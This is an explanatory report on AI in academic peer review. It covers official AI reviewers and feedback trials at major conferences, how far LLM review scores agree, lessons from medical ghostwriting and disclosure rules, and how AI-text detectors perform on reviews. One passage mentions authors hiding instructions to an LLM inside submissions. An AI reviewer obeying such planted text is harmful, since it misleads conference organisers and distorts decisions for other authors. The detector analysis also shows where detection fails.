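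Of the reviewers and chairs who responded, 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Nobody can tell from the pilot whether those changes led to better decisions, because every paper in full review had an AI review, leaving no comparison group. AAAI could at least have measured the effect on acceptances by withholding the AI review from a random tenth of the papers.

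### AI comments on a reviewer's draft

In 2025, ICLR gave AI a smaller role and tested it in a randomised trial. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes a system that commented on reviews people had already written. ICLR randomly selected about half of its 44,831 reviews for the system to check. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, the system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It then sent the reviewer suggestions, usually three or four.

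The system used five LLMs. Two drafted comments separately, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty comments, and a fifth formatted the result. The system withheld comments that failed automated tests, such as those that only restated the review. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review.

In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system flagged that the paper already gave results for Llama 2 and prompted the reviewer to specify what else they wanted to know. The reviewer revised the question to ask about Llama 3 and a particular dataset. The authors could then give a useful answer instead of pointing to a table the reviewer had missed.

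Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. The 26.6% figure excludes reviews that were selected for feedback but got no comments, mostly because they were already good. Reviews revised after feedback made up 22.4% of all selected reviews, still more than double the control group's rate.

Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues chose these reviews from those whose reviewers had adopted most of the suggestions, so the result does not describe every revision. Reviews revised after feedback also grew by 80 words on average, and the padding experiment at NeurIPS 2022 found that length alone can make a review look better. Papers whose reviewers were offered feedback had a slightly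 higher acceptance rate, 32.3% against 30.8%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

In this trial, reviewers had reached a verdict and submitted a complete review before the AI system commented. Thakkar and colleagues designed the system not to add new criticisms, and reviewers could ignore its comments, whereas the AI system at AAAI chose its own criticisms. An AI system that comments on a human's draft can make the reviewer's objections clearer, but it will not raise an objection that every human reviewer missed.

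The distinction did not always hold. One reviewer complained that a computer vision paper tested only classification. The system suggested two questions about adapting the method to other tasks, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback, so the paper's authors received AI-written questions as if they were the reviewer's own. ICLR had effectively built a small amount of hidden AI use into its own process, which it could have avoided by showing authors the suggestions alongside the final review.

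### Other designs from 2026

NeurIPS built an LLM into its reviewing site for the 2026 experiment, which compares unassisted reviewers with two groups who can use AI. Reviewers and authors must both consent. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which group wrote them, which avoids a weakness of the AAAI survey. NeurIPS also logs what reviewers type into the tool and what it returns, with names replaced by random codes, so the organisers can see whether a reviewer asked for an explanation of a proof or for a list of weaknesses.

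*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (University of Texas at Austin, 2026) describes an anonymous survey about how useful and accurate reviews written by LLMs are. Taking part doesn't affect the decision about a paper, so authors have less reason to flatter or attack a review in the hope of getting accepted.

AI can also do less than a full review. Kim and colleagues name the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) among venues that use LLMs to look for flaws during review. The AAAI results suggest that AI is better suited to this than to judging a paper's importance, and an editor can often verify a specific error. At ICML 2026, authors could get AI comments before they submitted. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues explain in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that the comments came from a Google tool and that only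 the submitting authors saw them. Authors could therefore ignore a comment they disagreed with without worrying that an area chair would believe it.

### Would the same paper get the same score again?

An official AI system would be unreliable if its scores for the same paper changed from run to run. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested this in October 2026 with nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers. According to *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), they had each model review each paper ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave all ten reviews the same score for only 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

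Ten identical scores in a row is a strict test, however. A model with a 94.5% chance of giving its usual score on every run of every paper would produce that 56.5%. The deviations were also small. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers. Voss treats even a one-point change as a basic failure, but many careful people would change a borderline paper's score by a point if they scored it again a week later.

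Other tests found similar variation between repeated reviews. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), the two most consistent of six AI reviewers changed their rating of a paper in 5% and 6% of repeats when asked only for a rating. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had several models review ten papers ten times each. Most models' scores typically varied by about half a point around their average, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's varied by 1.24 points.

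Switching models changes AI verdicts on papers much more than rerunning the same model does. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) tested twenty models on papers submitted to ICLR 2027. The share of papers rated good enough to accept was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, than with Opus 4.6, released that February. Two versions of Gemini differed by 53 points. Telling the Opus models that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions did not close the gap. Running the same version twice changed the accept-or-reject verdict on at most five of about two dozen papers.

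The two Opus versions still ranked the papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order. The main difference was that the newer version scored more harshly. A conference that accepted every paper above a fixed AI score could therefore halve or double its acceptance rate by updating the model. It could prevent this by using one version for all papers and checking that version's scores against human decisions beforehand. Reviewers who each choose their own chatbot cannot coordinate in this way.

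Models from different families disagree just as badly. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four LLMs review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them, and another did so for all of them. Verma tested six OpenAI models on 137 papers from a 2017 conference. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions, but four of the models accepted nearly all the papers they were given. AAAI was sensible to leave scores out of its AI reviews.

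### Human reviewers disagree too

Human scores are an inconsistent standard. Guo found that across 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions, one reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of the other two. *DeepInstructor* (2026) found a correlation of 0.18 in a separate analysis of 112,001 pairs of reviewers.

The best-known evidence comes from 2014, when NeurIPS, then called NIPS, sent some papers to two separate groups of reviewers. As *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) recounts, the results suggested that only 43% of accepted papers would be accepted again if the conference repeated the process. The same paper used simulations to estimate this figure at 75% for ICLR 2017 and 66% for ICLR 2020.

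The 56.5% and 43% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the AI is more reliable. The Auckland team compared one model with itself, whereas NIPS compared different groups of people. Nobody ran the equivalent test on a human reviewer, who would have had to assess the same paper ten times with no memory of the earlier attempts. *APRES* (2026) made a fairer comparison by running committees of AI reviewers in a test modelled on the NeurIPS experiments, and found them more consistent than human committees.

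Consistency is useful only if the judgements are good, since a system that rejected every paper would be perfectly consistent. Human reviewers sometimes disagree because one of them knows about a flaw that the others missed. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) used 1,404 conference submissions to test whether AI reviewers also catch different flaws from one another. A single AI reviewer's scores agreed with human scores about as well as another human's did. But eight AI reviewers together scored papers only as well as two or three people, because they tended to make the same errors. Their pooled comments still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

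Mixing models from different companies did not solve the problem, and neither did five other remedies. One AI review alongside several human ones therefore seems worthwhile. A conference would gain much less from adding seven more, and would lose a lot by replacing its human reviewers with AI.

### The case against deploying AI reviewers now

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that current AI systems should not write reviews at all. They say that any system that writes reviews must, at a minimum, preserve the variety of expert opinion and prevent authors from raising their scores without improving the science. They found that current systems do not preserve that variety, and that authors can raise a paper's AI scores without improving the science by having an LLM rewrite it.

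To test variety, Baumann and colleagues used software to measure how similar reviews of the same paper were in meaning and wording. Across 60 papers, the average similarity was 0.811 for human reviews and 0.882 for AI reviews. AI reviewers also reused phrases across papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no comparable phrase appeared in more than 1% of the human reviews.

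Some of this similarity is only shared writing style, which would not matter much. But the gap widened when the comparison covered only weaknesses and questions, so the criticisms themselves probably overlapped. The gap was much smaller among real ICLR 2026 reviews of different papers, where similarity was 0.486 for reviews that a detector classed as fully AI-generated and 0.467 for the rest.

Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. For a randomly chosen pair of accepted and rejected papers, human scores ranked the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because area chairs saw the human scores before deciding, and those scores influenced their decisions. Area chairs could also have discounted reviews that seemed AI-generated.

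These objections apply most strongly to AI reviewers that score papers or replace people. AAAI's system did neither, and Baumann and colleagues cite its survey to support their view that AI reviews do not substitute for human ones. Their call for rigorous tests before deployment is more convincing. If a conference repeats AAAI's exercise without a comparison group, it will again learn what people think of the reviews but not how the reviews affect decisions. In a survey about ICLR 2025, 56% of reviewers did not support official AI reviews.

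### Would an official tool reduce hidden use?

The argument that AI will take part in peer review anyway depends on an official system replacing some of the secret use. Such a system might do that for a reviewer who wants a second opinion on a proof, but it helps a reviewer who is short of time much less. AAAI's AI reviews did not replace any human reviews, so each reviewer still had a full review to write and the same reason to let a chatbot write it.

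An official AI review could make cheating easier. If reviewers can read it before submitting their own, they can rephrase its criticisms without opening a chatbot. Withholding it until the human reviews are in would protect their independence, but then it could not help reviewers write better first drafts. Some reviewers may also conclude that if the organisers use AI, they can too.

An interactive tool like the one at NeurIPS offers more direct help, but its log may put reviewers off. A reviewer who wants to ask for a verdict has an obvious reason to do it outside the logged tool. Kim and colleagues cite a study of other workplaces in which employees preferred a commercial AI tool to the ones their organisations had approved. They also cite a survey of 48,340 people in which over half of the employees reported concealing their use of AI. Reviewers would probably need an official tool at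 least as good as their usual chatbot, and some assurance that honest use would not count against them.

Verma points out that the AAAI pilot gives no information about reviewers' own use of AI. The NeurIPS logs do not cover this use either, because they record only activity in the official tool, and a reviewer in the unassisted group can still use ChatGPT privately. But NeurIPS is also surveying participants. If it asks all three groups about private chatbot use and they answer honestly, lower use among reviewers with the official tool would suggest that the tool replaces some hidden use, while equal use would suggest that reviewers use the tool in addition to their own chatbots.

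## What disclosure reforms changed in medicine

Medical journals asked authors to declare hidden help long before reviewers used chatbots. Since the 1980s, editors, drug companies and the US government have introduced a series of disclosure rules. Ghostwriting in leading journals probably became less common, but guest authorship hardly changed, and many doctors still leave company payments out of their declarations. Researchers know about the missing payments mainly because companies now have to report them separately.

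### Seven reforms

| Reform | What it requires | Who supplies the information |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship criteria, 1985 | Every named author must have done substantial work on the study and the text and approved the final version | The authors |
| Contributor statements, late 1990s | Authors list what each of them did | The authors |
| Editors' joint statement on sponsors, 2001 | Authors describe the sponsor's part in the study, and at many journals one of them signs that they had access to the data | The authors |
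| Good Publication Practice, 2003 | Drug companies name an article's professional writers and who paid them | The companies, voluntarily |
| Trial registration, 2005 | Whoever runs a trial publishes its plan before enrolling patients | The researchers or sponsor, before they know the results |
| Common conflict-of-interest form, 2009 | Authors report payments, grants and help with writing | The authors |
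| Open Payments, 2013 | Companies report what they pay US doctors and teaching hospitals | The companies, by law |

Four of these reforms depend entirely on what authors say about themselves, and an editor usually has nothing to check a false statement against. Registration, by contrast, lets anyone compare a published article with the plan and see whether the researchers changed what the trial was meant to measure. But editors introduced registration to stop researchers from burying or reshaping disappointing trials, and a registered plan need not show who will write the article.

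Open Payments, which Congress created in 2010, does not depend on doctors' honesty because companies report the payments. Companies that fail to report risk large fines, according to *Industry payments to physician journal editors*. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (2024) dates nationwide reporting to August 2013 and the first public data to September 2014.

A company could keep control of an article and still meet the authorship criteria, because an academic who revised and approved its draft could qualify as an author. Bosch and colleagues thought this made the criteria nearly useless against ghostwriting. *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011), by the PLoS Medicine editors, describes a similar complaint from Alastair Matheson, who had worked in medical communications for more than 20 years. He argued that companies were using the criteria to make ghostwriting almost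 legitimate. He wanted journals to list the companies and their writers as authors and to give as much weight to who originated an article as to who wrote it.

Acknowledgements could mislead readers too. In 2001, a child psychiatry journal published a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. McHenry (2010) reports in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* that a writer at a communications company produced every draft with limited input from the named authors, and that the article made a failed trial look successful. The article acknowledged the writer in small print for "editorial assistance", which most readers would have taken to mean correcting the grammar.

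*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, recommends that authors describe any steps they took to stop their conflicts of interest from influencing the trial, as well as list their ties.

### Fewer ghost authors, about as many guests

The best evidence of change comes from two surveys of authors at leading medical journals. *Prevalence of articles with honorary authors and ghost authors* (Flanagin, Carey and colleagues, 1998) covered articles from 1996. *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals* (Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues, 2011) repeated the survey for articles from 2008, with corresponding authors replying for 630 of 896 articles in six journals. Honorary authors are people named as authors who did not do enough to qualify, so the term includes guest authors.

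| Articles with | 1996 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost authors | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Honorary authors | 19.3% | 17.6% |
| Either or both | 29.2% | 21.0% |

Chance could easily explain the small fall in honorary authorship, but it is less likely to explain the larger fall in ghost authorship. If the reforms caused the improvement, it was the earlier ones that did so, because the common form and Open Payments came after 2008. The surveys cannot establish that the reforms caused it, because they had no comparison group and did not cover the same six journals. PLoS Medicine was in the later survey but did not exist in 1996. Authors may also have become more reluctant to admit to a practice that was by then widely known to be wrong.

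The PLoS Medicine editors wrote in 2011 that there was "no evidence" that ghostwriting had abated. That was too strong, given the decline Wislar and colleagues found, but the editors were right to distrust figures that depend on authors' admissions. In *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007) instead compared the original plans of 44 company-initiated trials from the mid-1990s with the published articles. They found evidence of ghost authors in 33 (75%), which shows how much a trial's earlier documents can reveal. The 75% is not a corrected version of the survey figure, because most of the missing people were statisticians rather than hired writers, and one would expect ghost authors to be most common in company trials.

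The wording of a question also has a large effect on the answers. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* (2024) pooled 19 surveys, all of low methodological quality. Researchers who were shown the official criteria and asked whether a co-author was honorary said yes in 18% of cases. When they instead listed what each co-author had done and someone else compared the list with the criteria, the figure was 51%. People seem much more willing to describe a colleague's small contribution than to call the authorship dishonest.

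Journals can also get very different answers from similar authors. *Authorship Criteria and Disclosure of Contributions* (2004) judged authors by their published contributions and found that 21.5% were honorary in the Annals of Internal Medicine, 9.5% in the BMJ and 0.5% in JAMA. Differences in authors' honesty alone are unlikely to explain a more than 40-fold gap between the Annals and JAMA, and the paper suggested that the journals' different procedures might explain it. If so, a low rate of declared problems may reflect the form more than the authors' conduct.

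### Checking declarations against payments

Once companies published their payments, researchers could count the ones doctors had not disclosed. *Accuracy of conflict-of-interest disclosures reported by physicians* (2009) compared payments from five makers of artificial hips and knees with what doctors taking part in a 2008 orthopaedic meeting had declared. The doctors had disclosed 245 of 344 payments, or 71.2%. The rate was 79.3% for payments directly related to a presentation and about 50% for unrelated ones.

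A mismatch between a declaration and a payment record does not prove that anyone meant to hide something. Of the 36 doctors who explained an omission, 38.9% said the payment had nothing to do with their talk, 13.9% said they had misunderstood the rules, and 11.1% said they had disclosed the payment but the programme had left it out. These doctors had an obvious interest in giving innocent explanations, and most of the doctors the researchers contacted did not answer.

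Surgeons were still failing to disclose large payments fifteen years later. Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky (2026), in *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations*, checked 683 US physicians listed as authors on talks at a surgical society's meetings in 2023 and 2024. Of the 165 who had received more than $10,000 from companies in the previous two years, only about half had disclosed any tie. Disclosure did not improve significantly between the two meetings. Some of those who disclosed no tie had declared no "relevant" conflicts, and Chhabra and colleagues want societies to forbid that word so that audiences can decide what is relevant.

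Many such studies find large discrepancies. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (Lexchin, 2026) cites a systematic review that found mismatches for 81% of articles and 66% of authors. Authors with the most to hide may be worse at disclosing. *Conflict of interest reporting by authors involved in promotion* (2012) followed doctors whom whistleblowers had linked to illegal or unapproved drug marketing, and only one in seven had adequately disclosed the connection in later articles.

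Payment records also revealed industry ties among peer reviewers, whom most earlier reforms had not covered. Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Payments by Drug and Medical Device Manufacturers to US Peer Reviewers*, looked up 1,962 US physicians who had reviewed for the BMJ, JAMA, The Lancet or the New England Journal of Medicine. Between 2020 and 2022, companies made payments to 58.9% of them or to their institutions for research they led. Nguyen and colleagues did not know whether any payments were related to a paper the physician had reviewed.

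Reviewers' own declarations suggest that conflicts are much less common than the Open Payments data indicate. *Conflict of interest in the peer review process* (2023) examined two samples of published review reports, in which 2% and 4% of reviewers declared a conflict and nearly a third made no statement either way. The two studies covered different reviewers, so the gap between their figures does not measure undeclared conflicts. Without Open Payments, only the low figures would have been available.

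These records are laborious to use and incomplete. The three surgeons who checked the SAGES meetings all worked on extracting the data. They called the work extraordinarily labour-intensive and did not think societies should have to repeat it for every meeting. The records can also be wrong. They list payments to one of the three surgeons, Atul Madan, that probably belong to a namesake, and nobody has corrected them. Doctors in Britain can opt out of the industry's register, and Lexchin reports that only about 55% of the value of payments there appears under a named individual.

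Disclosure did little to stop the payments. Between 2014 and 2018, the share of US doctors receiving them fell, but the total value of payments stayed about the same outside primary care. Doctors who received more than $50,000 a year continued to get as much or more. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes a similar result from earlier state laws, under which payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Perhaps doctors were embarrassed to have small gifts such as free lunches listed, while those with lucrative consultancies had already decided they could defend them.

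Researchers disagree about whether Open Payments changed what doctors prescribed. Lexchin finds no evidence that it did. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (2026) cites earlier studies that linked the law to fewer brand-name prescriptions, but only for certain drugs and regions. The companies' reports did far more to expose hidden ties than the authors' declarations had, but it is much less clear that the reports changed anyone's conduct.

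### What reviewers did when they knew

Disclosure is supposed to help readers judge a text. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested whether it helps peer reviewers do so, in a trial at the Annals of Emergency Medicine from 2014 to 2018. Within a day of receiving a manuscript, about half of the reviewers received an email with the authors' answers to the common conflict-of-interest form. Reviewers of the same manuscript were assigned alternately to receive the email or not, so the trial could compare reviews of the same paper with and without disclosure.

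Seeing authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures made no detectable difference to reviewers' ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers who had seen the disclosures rated papers at 2.74 on average, and those who had not rated them at 2.70. For papers with a declared conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, a gap that could be due to chance. The journal's editors had said that it would typically take a difference of 0.4 to change their decision, and the trial was easily large enough to detect that.

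In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received the disclosure remembered receiving it. Reviewers said that conflicts of interest mattered and that they could correct for them. Yet of the 221 who answered a question about their written comments, 81% said the disclosure had not affected those comments at all.

The reviewers may have noticed the disclosures but had reason not to change their scores. The form counts government and university grants, which a reviewer can often reasonably ignore, as well as company money. Only 115 of the 525 papers with a declared conflict reported commercial funding. Their scores were again almost identical, 2.88 and 2.85, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. John and colleagues also point out that nobody had told the reviewers what to do about a conflict. Reviewers could have recommended rejection, read the methods more closely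 or asked for another expert, with no agreement on which was right.

Disclosure can also make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser. The guessers earned more for accuracy, but some advisers earned more when the guess was high. These advisers exaggerated the value, and exaggerated it more when the guessers knew about their incentive. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

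Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest may feel morally free to exaggerate, and they may also exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Only the first reason applies easily to AI use. A reviewer who has declared using ChatGPT might feel less obliged to check its criticisms because the area chair has been warned. But an ordinary reviewer earns nothing from a higher or lower score, so has no similar reason to exaggerate. Nobody seems to have tested either effect on reviewers who disclose AI use.

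People may also react more strongly to declared AI help than to declared financial conflicts. The evaluators in Li and colleagues' experiment marked manuscripts down for declared AI help, but the emergency medicine reviewers did not do the same for financial conflicts. A conference therefore cannot assume that area chairs will ignore AI declarations, or that they will weigh them sensibly.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

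The closest resemblance between a guest author and a person who submits a chatbot's review under their own name is that both conceal a contributor. The editor or area chair thinks the reviewer assessed the work alone, when something else did much of it. But a journal could have named a medical ghostwriter, questioned them about conflicts of interest and held them accountable. If a reviewer names ChatGPT, the area chair learns which tool to be wary of but can still question only the reviewer.

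Undisclosed AI reviews also borrow a person's authority, much as ghostwritten papers do. McHenry describes physicians who defended themselves by saying they had read a ghostwritten manuscript and agreed with it. A reviewer who reads a chatbot's criticisms and finds them convincing can make the same excuse. But agreeing with an argument takes much less expertise than noticing what it leaves out. Drug companies wanted famous names to impress thousands of doctors, whereas a reviewer's name is hidden from the authors and can impress at most the area chair.

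The comparison is weakest on commercial interest. McHenry reports that communications companies charged $18,000 to $40,000 per manuscript, and their clients expected the articles to help sell a drug. Most reviewers have no sponsor influencing what they write. An AI company may have a stake in papers about its own models, but that is very different from choosing the message of a particular review. An author who hides instructions to an LLM in a submission is a closer match. Like Wyeth with its planned messages, that author has a stake in the conclusion and puts words into a text that a supposedly independent expert will sign.

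Medical ghostwriting and undeclared AI use in peer review also differ in intent. According to a former medical writer whom McHenry cites, agencies systematically removed the names of the agency, the writer and the drug company from electronic files, which takes planning. A reviewer may stay silent because the form has no question about AI, because they have misread the policy or because they know they have broken it. Only the last closely resembles what the agencies did. Organisers who treat every undeclared use as fraud will therefore often misjudge the reviewer's intent, even when they are right that the review used AI.

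AI-assisted reviewing happens on a far larger scale than medical ghostwriting. When one communications company was preparing 85 papers on the antidepressant Zoloft for Pfizer, people regarded it as an enormous campaign. If the estimate that AI generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 is right, that one conference received more than 15,000 AI-generated reviews. Each review does less damage than a ghostwritten article, because it affects only one paper, while a company might distribute more than a million reprints of an article about a bestselling drug. Nobody coordinates the reviews, although reviewers who use the same model may repeat its mistakes.

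Finally, medicine and peer review differ in who holds the evidence. Courts could make drug companies hand over their drafts and emails. The equivalent for a review is a conversation on the reviewer's own AI account, which the reviewer can delete and which a conference cannot force the AI company to hand over. But an area chair can check the text itself more easily, because everyone who handles a conference review also has the paper it is about, whereas a journal's reviewers could not see the raw data behind the paroxetine trial.

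### Lessons for each of the four views

Medicine offers some support for banning AI from peer review. Lexchin argues that restricting doctors' contact with companies works better than requiring doctors to disclose it, citing a general practice in Brisbane that stopped making appointments for sales representatives and refused promotional material. After three months, the practice had 32% fewer promotional items and 59% fewer free-sample tablets, and its doctors prescribed significantly more generic drugs. This was one small clinic with no comparison group. More importantly, bans seem to work where someone can enforce them, and a conference can't control a reviewer's use of a chatbot the way a receptionist can turn away a salesperson.

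People who favour disclosure can learn from how medical forms failed. The honorary authorship surveys suggest that a conference should ask reviewers what the AI system did, and let the organisers decide whether that amounts to writing the review. In medicine, "editorial assistance" was used to describe writing an entire article, and "polishing" could easily be used to describe writing an entire review. The form should also not let reviewers omit what they consider irrelevant. Area chairs need instructions too, such as to check any criticism that came from an AI system against the paper before relying on it. John and colleagues similarly propose that medical journal editors could bring in an extra reviewer or an expert on methods when a conflict of interest is serious.

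Even a very good disclosure form would be a self-report. ICLR's 2027 rule requires more evidence, but the reviewer supplies the original draft and the chat record. A real equivalent of Open Payments would require AI companies to tell conferences which reviewers had uploaded which submissions. The companies would have to search their users' private conversations to do this, and they would miss anyone running a model on their own computer. I doubt many researchers would accept such surveillance to catch a careless review.

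The history of ghostwriting is mostly a warning against judging only the finished review. Medical editors judged finished articles for years and published many that companies had written. But much of what made those articles dangerous was not in the text, while an area chair can check a review's criticisms against the paper. Judging only the text is therefore more promising for peer reviews than it was for drug articles, provided that someone has time to check. It still would not reveal that the same model had shaped hundreds of reviews, because an area chair sees only the papers assigned to them.

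A conference that runs its own labelled AI reviews can identify them from its logs instead of relying on disclosure, much as a trial register holds a trial's original plan. Such records can still be incomplete. Companies did not have to report payments to nurse practitioners and physician assistants until 2021, although these clinicians also prescribe drugs. The logs of an official AI system have a larger gap because they omit private chatbots. It would be a mistake for organisers to treat the absence of a log entry as evidence that a reviewer worked alone, just as it is a mistake to take "no relevant conflicts" to mean no payments.

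## How far AI-text detectors can be trusted on peer reviews

Logs and disclosure forms don't reveal undisclosed use of private chatbots, so organisers who suspect it often have only the review to examine. An AI-text detector is software that estimates from the text alone whether an AI system wrote it. The best detectors now recognise nearly all fully AI-generated reviews and rarely flag reviews written without AI. They are less reliable on reviews that people wrote and then polished with AI, a use many conferences allow.

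### Two kinds of detector

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, which works by giving a probability to each possible next word. After "The paper is well", a model might give "written" a probability of 70% and "caffeinated" almost none. LLMs tend to choose likely words, so another language model usually finds their text more predictable than a person's. The simplest detector of this kind, LogLikelihood, takes the logarithm of each word's probability given the words before it and averages the results:

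score = (1/n) × [log p(word 1) + log p(word 2 | word 1) + … + log p(word n | all earlier words)]

A word with a probability of 50% adds -0.7 to the sum of log probabilities, and one with a probability of 1% adds -4.6. A score close to zero therefore means the text is predictable, and the detector flags anything above a chosen threshold. Fast-DetectGPT also uses the probabilities of the alternatives to each word, and Binoculars compares the probabilities from two related models. These methods need no training examples, but they can flag human-written reviews because people also write predictable sentences and reviews are full of stock phrases.

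The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI text. According to *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026), Pangram's developers take text they know a person wrote and have an LLM write something new on the same topic. Because the topic is the same, the classifier has to learn differences in the writing. The developers also have LLMs edit parts of the human texts, so that the classifier can learn to recognise text that mixes human and AI writing.

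A detector's false positive rate is the share of innocent reviews that it flags. Which reviews count as innocent depends on the conference's rules, since a review polished with AI breaks them only where such use is banned.

### A test on 50,156 reviews

The most thorough test of AI-text detectors on peer reviews comes from Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They took 3,499 reviews from conferences held between 2013 and 2017 to ensure that the reviews were written without LLMs. They used LLMs to produce other versions, for a total of 50,156 reviews, including 2,000 they altered further to test the detectors' robustness.

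The reviews represent five levels of AI help. The LLM wrote the first group from only the paper and the conference's guidelines. For the second, it also received advice on how to review well. For the third, it expanded the main points of a human review, as a reviewer might ask a chatbot to turn notes into paragraphs. For the fourth, it only polished a human review. The fifth group consisted of the unedited human reviews.

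The table gives the share of reviews that each detector labelled as AI in the harder part of the test, which used five LLMs and at least four prompts for each level. Pangram and GPTZero can also label a text "Mixed", which Saha and colleagues did not count as AI here.

| Detector | AI, guidelines only | AI, with reviewing advice | AI, from human notes | Human, AI-polished | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
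| Pangram | 97.0% | 99.3% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 95.8% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 68.2% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0% | 40.9% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 22.3% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Overall, Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and GPTZero caught 95.8%. Detectors that rely on the text's predictability did much worse. Fast-DetectGPT was almost perfect on an easier set of reviews from two older LLMs, but missed around 30% of the fully AI-generated reviews when the models were newer and the prompts more varied.

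Pangram's perfect record on human reviews may slightly overstate its accuracy. The reviews had been public for years, so Pangram and GPTZero may have trained on them, which Saha and colleagues note would make their results optimistic. Even with this possible advantage, the detectors mislabelled about 3% of the polished reviews. Pangram separately reports wrongly flagging about 1 in 10,000 human texts.

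The chance of a false flag also depended heavily on which LLM polished the review. Pangram mislabelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5, 5.3% by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% by a Qwen model. GPTZero's rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 9.2% for Qwen. Reviewers now use newer models, so the average of about 3% is only a rough guide to their risk of being falsely flagged.

If a conference bans AI use, polishing a review with AI breaks the rule. Pangram would miss most of these violations, since it labelled 74.7% of polished reviews "Human". GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of them "Human", so it would catch far more, but it also flagged 1% of the reviews written without AI. A conference with a ban would have to decide whether catching reviewers who polish with AI is worth the extra false accusations.

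### Extra clues from the paper

Conference organisers, unlike most people who use detectors, also have the paper that the text is about. Saha and colleagues tried several ways to use it. In one, they gave the predictability detectors the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion, since an LLM that wrote a review would probably have been given them too. Fast-DetectGPT then caught more AI-generated reviews, but it also flagged 9.5% of the polished reviews, up from 4.6%.

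They also had LLMs write 45 reviews of each paper and measured how closely a suspect review resembled them. The most accurate version of this method still wrongly flagged 4% of polished reviews and 2% of human ones. A careful reviewer and an LLM can notice the same missing experiment, so a close resemblance does not show that the reviewer copied.

A classifier trained on peer reviews looked more promising. It wrongly flagged only 1.4% of LLM-polished reviews when its training data included examples from the same LLMs. But when Saha and colleagues left Qwen out of the training, it wrongly flagged 11.5% of the reviews that Qwen had polished. Organisers could face the same problem, because they cannot know beforehand which new models their reviewers will use.

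### When polishing becomes writing

Saha and colleagues took care that the LLM only polished the reviews. They told it to preserve the content, did not show it the paper, and discarded any review that came back more than a quarter longer. They also inspected the polished reviews that the commercial detectors labelled as AI and found no new technical content.

With less careful prompts, LLMs often added points of their own. This happened more when the prompt included the paper, set a generous word limit or did not tell the LLM to keep the content. Pangram labelled about 20% of the resulting reviews as AI. Those flags are harder to call wrong, because the LLM supplied part of the assessment the reviewer submitted, even if the reviewer wanted only better English.

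Lighter tools seem less likely to get a human review labelled as AI. When Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion from Grammarly in 100 human reviews, Pangram labelled 89 "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". Translation carried more risk. To imitate reviewers who write in Chinese, they translated English reviews into Chinese and back, and Pangram labelled 1.1% or 4.5% of the results as AI, depending on which service handled each direction. A real reviewer's text would be translated only once, so its risk may be lower.

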